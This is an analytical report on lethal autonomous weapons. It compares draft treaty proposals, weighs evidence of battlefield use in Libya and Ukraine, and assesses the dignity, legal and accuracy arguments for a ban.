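None of the proposals is law, so the table shows what each would do if states turned it into a treaty. "Untouched" means only the existing laws of war would apply.

| Weapon | Guterres | ICRC | Elements text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's anti-missile gun | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Drone that homes in on a vehicle its operator chose | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
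| Loitering munition that searches an area for radars | Probably restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Loitering munition that searches for people | Unclear | Prohibited | Restricted, unless it cannot comply with existing law |

#### The ship's gun

In automatic mode, a ship's anti-missile gun selects and engages targets by itself. The Leiden University dissertation chapter *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the US Navy's description of one such gun, the Phalanx, as able to search for, track and fire at a target and assess the kill autonomously. The gun still meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon if an officer watches it and can override it. In a submission on the General Assembly's 2023 resolution, the United States counts "operator-supervised" weapons as autonomous.

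Each proposal would still allow the gun, because it defends one ship, its crew can turn it off, and the ICRC lists missiles first among permitted targets. The elements text would cover the gun even if navies called it defensive, because its characterisation of autonomous weapons does not depend on their purpose. But navies would probably have to change very little. It is less clear that the gun would be allowed if its crew left it in automatic mode near a busy airport or set it to fire at small boats. The ICRC's rule would forbid a target profile that matched small boats in general, because fishing boats are not military by nature.

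#### The drone with a chosen target

A drone that homes in on a vehicle its operator picked out is the easiest case, because a person has selected the target. US policy treats it similarly. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that the Pentagon classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous when they pursue targets a human has identified.

The exception in the elements text is less clear when the operator chooses more than one vehicle. Norway told the expert group that it would count a vehicle with a known number plate as a specific target and "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" as a specific group, but not enemy vehicles in general. This distinction becomes harder to apply if the convoy scatters and its lorries mix with civilian traffic. The drone is still pursuing a group that a person chose, but its software now has to identify which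 lorries belong to that group.

States also disagreed about how much the operator must consider in advance. Norway, following Brazil, wanted the exception to apply only if the operator had considered the circumstances of the strike as well as the target. Israel answered that a human has already made the critical judgement by choosing the target. The closing explanation by In den Bosch contains no condition about circumstances, which favours Israel's reading. On that reading, the rules might not cover a drone even if it took half an hour to reach the vehicle the operator had chosen, and the vehicle was by then outside a school.

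#### The munition that searches for radars

The Harpy, an Israeli munition that Sari describes in Articles of War, can take off without information about a target's location. It attacks radars whose signals match a stored library and breaks off the attack if they stop transmitting. People choose the category of target and the machine finds the individual radar, so the exception in the elements text would not apply.

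The ICRC would allow the Harpy within limits of area and time, because military radars are on its list of permitted targets, provided the signal library could tell them from civilian ones. Guterres's version is harder to apply. The Harpy breaks off when a radar goes silent, but that automatic response doesn't give a human the power to intervene. A munition that nobody can recall would fail his second-tier condition that a human be able to intervene and switch the weapon off. It would not necessarily fall in his first tier, because somebody could still use it lawfully over an empty stretch of coast. The two tiers therefore overlap in practice, because a second-tier condition can rule out a design altogether.

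The elements text leaves open whether choosing the library, the area and the flight time beforehand is enough control. In 2025 the chair asked delegations whether people can exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. In effect, Türkiye answered yes in its statement on the final evening.

#### The munition that searches for people

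The proposals differ most over munitions that search for people to attack. The ICRC would prohibit them entirely, including their development. The elements text has no special rule for them, so an army could use one wherever it could show that the weapon would distinguish fighters from civilians and spare those who surrender. Few battlefields meet those conditions, but a government might argue that a fenced border strip does.

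This weapon is presumably what Guterres has in mind when he condemns machines that take lives. But under his two-part condition, a munition that monitored a small area for ten minutes, with an operator able to call it off, could fall outside the first tier. Negotiators who wanted to carry out his evident intention would do better to adopt the ICRC's clause.

Even that clause may have a gap. The ICRC drafted it for insertion into the elements text, so it applies only to weapons within the text's characterisation. If an operator loads one person's photograph into a drone and sends it to find and kill that person, the operator has determined a specific target. The drone would then seem to fall under the exception, and the prohibition on targeting people would not apply to it. Under Norway's reading, the rules would cover the drone if the operator loaded photographs of three people in different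 places. The first drone seems no less concerning than the second.

### Why the definition matters

If a treaty simply banned autonomous weapons, its effect would depend on how it defined them. A definition limited to machines that nobody can switch off would allow all four of these weapons. A broad definition would ban the munition that hunts people, but also the ship's gun, which no navy is likely to give up.

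The United States long held that the expert group did not need a working definition, because international humanitarian law applies to every weapon. But it conceded in its submission that states had different views of what the talks should produce because they disagreed about which weapons were under discussion.

In the September debate, China warned of the opposite danger, that the definition would cover many weapons it does not regard as autonomous if the exception required people to determine the moment of engagement. It noted that weapons triggered passively by their targets have existed since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know when they will go off. Sea mines are an obvious example, though China did not name them.

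The two-tier approach eases this problem because a weapon can fall within the definition without becoming illegal. Governments can accept a broad definition if it brings only conditions that their air defences already meet. The expert group's characterisation is fairly broad, and governments probably accepted it partly because it has so few consequences for the weapons it covers. Stronger prohibitions would give them more reason to dispute the definition. The ICRC's proposal avoids some of that dispute by basing its ban on the type of target, which would leave missile defences legal however broadly states define an autonomous weapon.

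## Are autonomous weapons already in use?

Armed forces have used autonomous weapons for more than 40 years, if the term includes naval guns that shoot down missiles by themselves. There is much less evidence for the use of drones that search for vehicles or people and attack them without an operator. Russia and Ukraine have both tested such drones, and a Russian one probably killed three civilians in July 2026, but there is no good evidence that any army uses them routinely. Guterres's remark that lethal autonomous weapons are passing from science fiction into military reality is about right for the newest drones but not for the naval guns.

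### Why the news reports disagree

UN News wrote in July 2026 that autonomous weapons were already the norm, but Reuters reported in August that nobody was known to have used one against people. By 25 August, UN News was more careful, mentioning only "unconfirmed reports" of fully autonomous drones in a story that Counter-IED Report republished as *UN chief, Red Cross renew call for rules on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

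Reports in November were also inconsistent. According to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV (2026), activists said that a few forces in conflict zones had already deployed armed drones able to strike targets independently, but that there had been no widespread rollout. The German agency DPA, cited by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026), reported that experts saw no evidence of any use in armed conflict. Rabechault and Zamora of Agence France-Presse wrote in *'A moral red line'?* that the weapons were not yet widespread, but that analysts had noted their use by Russia in Ukraine and in US attacks in Iran.

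Some of this disagreement is about how to define an autonomous weapon. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, was using the functional definition when he said in August that autonomous weapons already exist (Voice of America's Ukrainian service, 2026). Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher whom Rabechault and Zamora interviewed, counts even anti-personnel mines, because they explode when someone steps on them. By that standard, armies have used autonomous weapons against people since the nineteenth century.

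The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sets a far higher standard. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* defines autonomy as the ability to accomplish goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable environments, and concludes that it was not yet present on the Ukrainian battlefield. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a system that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, identifies a target and chooses how to strike it, and judges that nobody has fielded one. A drone that selected and struck its target on its own would meet the functional definition, but it would not meet this one if people had planned its route.

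Other reports use the term too broadly. A policy paper by the Hamburg research institute GIGA (2026) lists Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan among the places where autonomous weapons are deployed, but Lavender, the best-known Israeli software in Gaza, is a decision-support system that proposes targets to people. In April 2026 Ukraine announced that it had captured a Russian position using only ground robots and drones, but The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) warned that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". In a comparable operation near Kharkiv in December 2024, soldiers steered the ground robots by remote control.

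The activists in the Associated Press story and the experts whom DPA cited were both talking about machines that can find and attack targets without a person, so definitions explain less of their disagreement. Part of it may arise because armed forces can deploy a drone that has this ability without using the ability. The rest depends on whether the reported cases are believable, and campaigners accept more of them. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch as *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International spoke of growing reports that armed forces are testing, integrating and deploying these weapons.

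### Guns and missile interceptors

The evidence is strongest for defensive weapons, because navies and manufacturers openly describe how they work. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on US and allied warships, entered service in 1980. A sailor switches it on and chooses the mode. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by AWS* that the gun can then perform every step without the operator, from detection and threat evaluation to firing and kill assessment. Automation is useful here because a missile flying just above the waves may hit the ship within a minute of being detected.

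Several land-based systems can do much the same. E-International Relations' *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (2021) lists the American Patriot and the Israeli Iron Dome beside the Phalanx and its land version, C-RAM. Iron Dome's computer predicts where an incoming rocket will land and ignores it if it is heading for open ground. The system can act alone, but the crew can keep the decision to launch an interceptor. The political scientist Tom Watts speaks of "latent autonomous functions", which a crew may or may not use. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British parliament, he observes that weapons with autonomous and automated functions are already widely used around the world.

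Few people object to these systems, because they shoot mainly at missiles, rockets and shells and follow fixed rules that they cannot alter. Some automated weapons on land are less limited. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) covered robotic sentry guns, which guard borders and bases, as well as the active protection systems that defend tanks against incoming rockets. Sentry guns are aimed at people, so it matters more who fires them. A sentry gun is autonomous if a guard only has to switch it on, but not if a guard has to approve each burst, no matter how much of the searching and aiming the gun does.

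### Munitions that hunt for radars

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles until it has a target. The standard example of an autonomous one is Israel's Harpy, which attacks radars. Its crew chooses the search area and loads a library of radar signals before launch. The Harpy then finds and attacks a radar without anyone seeing the target or approving the strike.

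Radars were an obvious first target for a weapon that searches the ground by itself, because a radar that is switched on broadcasts a distinctive signal that 1990s electronics could recognise without interpreting a picture. Trucks emit no signal that is as easy to recognise, and people emit even less.

Armies have bought the Harpy since the 1990s, and its buyers include China and India. Public evidence about particular Harpy strikes is much weaker than evidence about its design. The Harpy's successor, the Harop, has a better-known combat record because Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020. But the Harop also carries a camera that lets an operator find a target and direct the attack, so video of one diving at a vehicle does not show that software chose the vehicle.

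Most loitering munitions on the market probably work with an operator. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) found that many reportedly need a person to approve the strike, and linked this requirement to the number and variety of civilians and objects on the ground. It also found that newer models could stay in the air longer, cover wider areas and recognise more types of target. Each change makes it harder for the person launching the weapon to know what it will encounter.

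### Drones that finish an attack alone

By far the most common use of AI in Ukraine's drones is what soldiers call last-mile autonomy. The pilot marks a target on the video screen, and software steers the drone into it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because the pilot chose the target, but the pilot can no longer call off the attack once the link fails.

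Both armies want AI guidance because jamming makes so many radio-controlled drones fail near the front that a modest improvement pays for itself. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $150 and up. The company says the module makes hits two to five times as likely and adds 10 to 20 per cent to the price of a drone. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year.

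Ukrainian programmers tend to describe the technology modestly. In *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer who works with the National Guard and goes by "Jack" told Euromaidan Press that it amounted to "task-level autonomy", meaning functions such as automatic tracking and guidance in the final approach.

Journalists' descriptions often make the same drones sound more independent. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control. This could mean that the drones just keep following a target the pilot marked, as last-mile drones do, or that they look for a new one. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting from January, was clearer, describing drones that attack without human intervention "at the final stage".

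Even an official account can leave it unclear whether a human chooses the target. In September, Ukraine's defence ministry ran tests in which drones had to find a moving light armoured vehicle, lock on from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry said that a human decides to use the technology. That could describe a drone that highlights a vehicle and waits for the pilot's approval, or one that locks on to the first vehicle it recognises.

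### Drones said to find their own targets

The disputed cases involve drones that also choose their targets. Operators choose an area and load a target profile, such as images of trucks or fuel tanks. The drone flies there, perhaps navigating by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Its software searches for objects that fit the profile and selects one. The drone then dives at it, and the operators may never learn what it hit.

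#### Libya, 2020

The earliest well-known case comes from Libya's civil war. In 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo reported that commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating forces were "hunted down and remotely engaged" (quoted on the website AI Consciousness Tracker, 2026). The panel attributed the attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft or to lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with a warhead. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

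*Slaughterbots are here*, by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, treats the panel's report as the first documented use of an autonomous weapon. The report doesn't justify such a firm conclusion. Because the panel wrote "or", its sentence would be true even if remotely piloted aircraft had carried out every attack, and "remotely engaged" suggests that a person was in control. The panel described how the munitions were programmed but did not identify a strike in which software had chosen the target or report that a Kargu had killed anyone.

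STM, which makes the Kargu, has given differing accounts of how autonomous the weapon is. *Slippery Slope* (2021), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes STM as advertising that the Kargu can "autonomously fire-and-forget" after someone enters target coordinates. A weapon that flies to coordinates it was given has not found its own target. After the UN report appeared, STM said that a person must authorise each attack, according to the website Inhumain. The evidence from Libya shows that a weapon with some autonomous functions was in the war, but not how its operators used it.

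#### Ukraine's "Terminator mode", 2024

Ukrainian companies have made the boldest claims about their own products. Saker, a drone maker, said in 2023 that its Scout had carried out a few attacks without an operator. In June 2026, the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave *New Scientist* a more detailed account, of a test near the town of Chasiv Yar two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts his claim that, in a setting he called "Terminator mode", ten drones flew with their radio link switched off and their software found and attacked the targets without anyone's approval.

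Nobody watched the strikes as they happened. Piloted drones flew over the area afterwards, and their operators concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Flying over afterwards can plausibly establish the losses, but on a heavily contested front it can't show which weapon caused them, let alone how that weapon found its target.

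Kokhanovskyy also had a commercial interest, and the story, which concerns a single test, depends on his word. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and its official position is that Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. He spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. His account is slightly more credible because a developer who wanted to protect his government might have kept quiet.

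#### Russia's V2U and Shahed, 2025

The main claims about Russia's use of autonomous weapons in 2025 came from Ukraine, its enemy. OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025) summarises a June report by Ukrainian military intelligence that Russia was using a strike drone called the V2U in the Sumy region and that the drone searched for and selected targets by itself. The drone relies on computer vision and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer about the size of a bank card that hobbyists and start-ups use for robotics. CSIS considers the V2U the closest any country has come to full autonomy.

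A Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, made similar claims about the MS001, a version of the Shahed attack drone, saying that it "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands", according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Ukrainian investigators have the best access to fallen Russian drones, so their findings deserve weight. But Ukraine also wants tighter controls on the chips that reach Russia, and a general's description of a drone's capabilities is weaker evidence than a record of its actual behavior.

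#### Zaporizhzhia, 2026

The strongest case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The *New York Times* investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reconstructed the attack from interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

Russian operators launched about six small, fixed-wing Molniya drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres behind the front. The drones could follow landmarks using pictures of the terrain stored on board. Near the station, the software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. One drone missed and hit the wall of an apartment building. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

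The investigators thought nobody was steering the drones because they carried cameras but no antennas and sent no radio signals. The Russians had also not encrypted the drones' Jetson Orin modules, so the experts could read the terrain pictures and the code that specified what to attack. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with self-targeting AI.

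This evidence has gaps. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. Kramer and his colleagues saw two other drones, which had failed to explode. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, but this does not establish what the software did. Everyone who read the code was working with one side in the war. Because the fatal drone missed, its intended target is inferred from its programming.

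It is also debatable whether people or the software chose the target. The Hindustan Times wrote that the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. In Kramer's account, they programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. If the target was the station, people chose it and the software picked only the point of impact, much as a homing missile may aim for an aircraft's engine. If each tank is a separate target, the software chose among them. The second description seems better, because the drone was looking for a type of object and nobody had told it which one to hit. Still, it had considerably less autonomy than a weapon that searches a city for people to attack.

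The attack on the station was apparently one of many experiments. Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, against petrol stations and military recruitment centres. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths had been reported from those tests by late August. His admission does not strictly contradict Kyiv's statement that it fields no such weapons, but testing a weapon on an enemy in wartime is hard to distinguish from using it.

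The combined 2026 evidence makes it likely that Russia and Ukraine have both launched drones that choose targets by themselves. The evidence for Russia is physical, and for Ukraine it includes a minister's own statement. The older cases add less. Libya alone would be poor evidence that autonomous weapons had already killed people, and DPA's experts would have been right to reject it. But by November 2026, their view that there was no evidence of use in any armed conflict was too strong.

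### What Autonomous Weapons Watch found

*ООН настоява за ограничения на автономните оръжия* (2026), an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti, reports that by August 2026 Autonomous Weapons Watch had not seen any weapon in routine operational use that acts fully autonomously from radar detection to impact. Autonomous Weapons Watch is a Future of Life Institute project that tracks these weapons. The finding is credible partly because it comes from campaigners, who have reason to emphasise how far the technology has spread. Elsewhere, the institute states that weapons able to select and kill people are "already here". Both statements can be true if armies use such weapons only occasionally.

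Taken literally, the finding does not account for the Phalanx, which has been on warships since 1980 and can detect a target by radar and hit it by itself. The finding makes more sense as a statement about new, AI-based weapons used to attack.

The project did find automation spreading along the whole chain from sensor to strike. Software increasingly detects, classifies, tracks and ranks objects, plans routes and recommends attacks, while people formally keep some of the decisions. Vesti also describes the mass use of semi-autonomous drones, in which an operator chooses "the area or the general target" and AI handles the final guidance. If the operator chooses only an area, rather than a target such as a truck, the drone selects the target and would count as autonomous under the functional definition. Counts of autonomous weapons could therefore vary greatly depending on whether they include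 such drones.

### Why autonomy is hard to prove

Video of a strike does not show whether the drone found its own target or used last-mile guidance to reach one an operator had chosen. The two kinds of drone can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software and in what the operator does. The computer could show which kind was used, but most warheads destroy or badly damage it. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could examine the computers because some drones had failed to explode and their memory was unencrypted. Russia can easily encrypt the memory in future drones.

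Even intact wreckage rarely allows a single explanation, as the finds from Zaporizhzhia show.

| What investigators find | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No radio antenna | Nobody steered the drone by radio | It followed stored coordinates, or a pilot used a fibre-optic cable |
| A camera and a minicomputer | Software processed images during the flight | It used them only to navigate |
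| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drone followed landmarks | People had already fixed the target's location |
| Code trained to recognise certain objects | The drone could find a type of target | A pilot marked the target and the software only tracked it |

Each find is weak evidence alone, but together they are stronger. The blogger elmerdata (2026) notes in *Blitzkrieg* that the missing antennas would be equally consistent with a drone flying to stored coordinates. Recognition code makes that explanation less likely, because a drone that only has to reach a point on a map does not need software that recognises propane tanks. The missing antennas, in turn, make it less likely that a pilot marked the tank by radio. The closest thing to proof would be a log from the drone showing which objects it evaluated and when it selected one.

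Such logs may not exist or may never leave the army that owns them. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone without a data link leaves no operator's log or video feed, which investigators would normally ask for. Inspecting a weapon before its flight would also reveal little, because new software can change what it does. The Hindustan Times reported that the YFQ-44A, an American uncrewed jet still in testing, has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-air.

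The parties with the best information also have reasons to mislead. Manufacturers exaggerate their weapons' autonomy to attract buyers and play it down when somebody dies. A government may accuse its enemy of using autonomous weapons while denying that it uses them itself, and an army that has made an embarrassing mistake can blame either the operator or the machine.

Sometimes a military may not know whether it used AI in a strike. After reports that AI had contributed to US strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US defence department said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used, according to Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. The department had access to records that no outside investigator could see.

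## Do the moral, legal and security arguments for a ban hold?

The case for a ban is strongest against autonomous weapons that target people, and much weaker against those that attack missiles or radars. Campaigners usually combine four arguments, about human dignity, the laws of war, responsibility and security. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers developed most of these arguments between 2007 and 2013, when the weapons they had in mind were largely hypothetical. Some of the arguments remain more convincing than others, partly because the drones that Russia and Ukraine are now testing are much cruder than the intelligent machines those writers imagined.

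### Human dignity

The argument from dignity starts from the idea that killing someone requires a decision that only a person can make. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) compared killing in war with a criminal trial, where defendants have a right to question the rules and appeal to human reason. A computer that delivered verdicts would take that right away, even if its verdicts were good. Asaro argued that in war, too, nobody may hand the authority to use lethal force to an automated process, however accurate, and that a person has to make an informed decision in every case.

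Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar argument to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. He thought that even if autonomous weapons obeyed the laws of war and saved lives on average, it might still be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, and if it was, no benefit could justify using them. He argued that a person has to make that decision and feel the loss of each life. Machines, he wrote, "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power to decide whether people live or die.

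On this view, how people die matters as well as whether they die. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) points out that the concern applies particularly to soldiers, since it covers people the enemy may lawfully kill. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, used the same idea in his statement for the CCW Review Conference in November 2026. He said machines "cannot understand the value of human life", as quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*.

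Ariadna Pop, a Swiss diplomat with a doctorate in philosophy, objected that no weapon understands the value of life. She was giving her personal views in a 2018 ICRC blog post, *Autonomous weapon systems*. Campaigners often borrow from Immanuel Kant the idea that people have dignity because they can govern their own actions. Pop agreed that killing people against their will offends against this dignity, but said that killing them from a piloted aircraft does so just as much. She could find no explanation of why autonomous weapons were worse. She also considered an older account, on which dignity is a high rank that all humans share. Being killed by something of lower rank might then be an insult, but a fatal virus would also insult its victims, which seems absurd.

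Supporters of the argument can reply that autonomous weapons are wrong because no person decides to kill, regardless of what the machine understands. A shell understands nothing either, but the gunner who fires it has decided to kill. This version is better, but soldiers have long killed people without anyone making a decision about each individual. An artillery crew that shells a wood where it believes enemy troops are hiding does not know who is there. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, calls the supposed moral difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones "illusory".

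The gunners at least choose which wood to fire on and when. Users of autonomous weapons probably will not know what they will strike, or when and where, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The difference is real but one of degree, and it is smaller if the weapon searches one small area for ten minutes.

The example of landmines does not fully support either side. People who lay mines know where they are but not who will step on them, and most states have outlawed the anti-personnel kind. Heyns believed that the lack of a human decision was one reason for that ban. The ICRC, in its account of the campaign, gives more weight to the "landmine carnage" among civilians. The ban therefore shows that states will outlaw a weapon that kills without a human decision when it also does terrible harm, but not that they would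 outlaw one solely because no human makes the decision.

People at risk may also care more about surviving than about who or what makes the decision. If an autonomous weapon would kill five villagers where a piloted one would kill ten, the five who would be spared have a strong claim against anyone who would let them die for a principle, and Heyns's position requires him to reject that claim. Asaro tried to avoid the choice by arguing that if software can tell civilians from soldiers better than people can, armies should use it to advise the person who decides, which would save the same lives. This works for an attack that officers plan over several hours, but not when jamming has cut the radio link or a missile is seconds away, which is when armies most want autonomy.

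Some supporters of a ban accept much of this criticism. Amanda Sharkey (2018) concluded that autonomous weapons offend human dignity, but that other weapons do too. She did not consider dignity the most compelling reason for a ban, because its meaning varies too much between cultures and philosophers. She discussed Dieter Birnbacher's argument that the harm lies in the dread civilians feel when they live under a weapon they can neither predict nor escape. That harm is serious, but Sharkey noted that remotely controlled missiles and drones can cause it too.

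*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their targets, because official authorisation and routine wear away moral restraint. Evidence could test this claim, since if it is right, armies that use these weapons should become less careful over time. That would give even a government that cares only about results a reason to worry.

The dignity argument still helps decide which weapons to ban. It supports the ICRC's proposed prohibition on targeting people much better than it supports a ban on autonomous weapons in general, because nobody's dignity suffers when a ship's gun destroys a missile. Even as a case against targeting people, the argument depends on a premise that its opponents need not share. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* leaves open whether such weapons could, under some conditions, meet a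 standard of basic respect.

### Judgement under the laws of war

A munition searching a line of trenches might find three soldiers. One has dropped his rifle and is raising his hands, another is lying beside him with a stomach wound, and the third is crouching to reload. The law protects the first two and permits an attack on the third. A person watching could probably tell the difference, though not always. The software has to infer it from body heat, outlines and perhaps a video image. The signs also vary. A soldier may surrender by waving a shirt, or may raise only one arm because the other is broken, and a wounded soldier is still a lawful target if he keeps shooting.

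Heyns expected robots to have difficulty recognising when people were surrendering or injured. Thirteen years later, The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that human rights groups still had the same fear.

Civilians present a harder problem, because they lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the ICRC guidance that Asaro describes, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to harm one side's military operations or to hurt protected people or property, causes that harm directly, and is meant to support one side against another. A farmer who shoots at looters to protect his family does not meet the last condition, but on camera he may look exactly like a guerrilla who does.

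Proportionality also depends on circumstances that a sensor cannot detect. A bridge has great military value while tanks are approaching it and much less after they have crossed, so the civilian harm the law would tolerate may change within an hour. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided, and Heyns thought it remained to be seen whether anyone could turn that standard into a computer program.

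Asaro went further and argued that the law already requires human judgement, because it obliges combatants to deliberate about the lives at stake, not just perform a calculation. If so, using even a weapon that never made a mistake would be illegal. No treaty expressly states such a requirement. Heyns found some support in the Hague Convention's rule that a person command every combatant, but the unit that launches a munition also has a human commander, so the rule does not settle who must judge each strike. Asaro's claim works better as a proposal for a new treaty than as a reading of existing law.

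The more modest claim, that machines lack the judgement the law requires, is stronger in some settings than in others. Heyns accepted that a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, but doubted that one could if it had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. The ICRC (2021) attributes the problem to how difficult it is for users to anticipate or limit the effects of these weapons, which is also harder in a town than at sea.

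The legal argument therefore supports the two-tier approach better than it supports a complete ban. The ICRC's distinction between people and military objects matches the legal difficulty fairly well, but not perfectly, because a tank crew can also surrender. If they climb out with their hands up, a munition that recognises only the tank may destroy it while they are standing next to it.

Human Rights Watch adds that the weapons would probably discriminate, because their developers' biases can affect the programming and the choice of training data. For instance, a program trained mainly on pictures of young men in uniform might misread a man on crutches. Better data could reduce the problem, since it is partly one of accuracy, but an average error rate could hide higher error rates for some groups.

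Türk extended the argument to policing and opposed even "less-lethal" autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late* (2026). He said machines cannot assess whether force is necessary or whether a less harmful alternative is available. The point is stronger for police than for armies, because soldiers may attack an enemy who poses no immediate threat. But a CCW protocol would probably not help, because that convention deals with armed conflict. States that accepted Türk's argument would need another treaty or their own laws to act on it.

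### Whether machines would err less than soldiers

Soldiers break the laws of war too, often because they are frightened or angry. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines could eventually behave better. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure who is in front of it. It feels no panic or desire for revenge, and its sensors may see through smoke or walls. Arkin also thought software could avoid people's tendency under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. That tendency may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

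Arkin drew on a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of the soldiers and 60 per cent of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

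These figures are alarming, but they do not measure the mistakes of the people an autonomous weapon would replace. A loitering munition does work that would otherwise fall to a gunner or a drone pilot, not to a soldier searching houses or guarding prisoners. Gunners and drone pilots are usually some distance from the enemy and are more likely to misread a screen than to kick a civilian. Asaro observed that remote control already spares soldiers many of the pressures that Arkin blames for their errors, but Arkin worried that distance makes killing feel unreal. Neither argument shows how often a pilot would strike the wrong person, or how often a program would.

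Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a part of the software that would block any attack the laws of war prohibit. His laboratory built a prototype and tested it in simulation, but he did not present it as ready for use. In a 2013 essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he predicted that machines would comply with the law better than soldiers, "but not soon and not easily", and first in narrowly defined situations. He listed recognizing soldiers who are out of the fight as one of the unsolved problems. He supported a moratorium on the weapons until they met international standards, but wrote that if machines came to outperform people, there might be a moral duty to use them.

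Software that interprets images has improved enormously since then, and an argument based on what machines cannot do may stop being valid. Supporters of a ban therefore have good reason to put human dignity first, as *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* urges. Sharkey preferred the technical argument, and in 2018 she saw no reason to think that programming or training would give machines an understanding of right and wrong. But a weapon may not need moral understanding to spare a man with his hands up, just as a car doesn't need it to stop for a pedestrian. The case for human judgement is much stronger when somebody has to weigh civilian lives against a military gain.

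Fair tests could settle part of the dispute between Arkin and his critics. Testers would give the same missions to autonomous weapons and the piloted weapons they would replace, with similar sensors and the same time to decide. They could stage surrenders using actors and unarmed drones. They would count both the protected people each weapon would have hit and the lawful targets it missed, because counting only wrongful attacks would favor a weapon that never fired. The people playing the enemy should be free to use decoys and disguises, as real enemies will. The results would also depend on how readily tired or hurried pilots trusted what their screens showed.

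Such trials would have to be large. If a weapon spared all 300 surrendering soldiers in a test, the testers could be 95 per cent confident only that it would wrongly attack fewer than about 1 in 100. (After trials with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials.) The result would hold only for conditions like those of the test, so a weapon that passed in open fields might still fail in a burning village.

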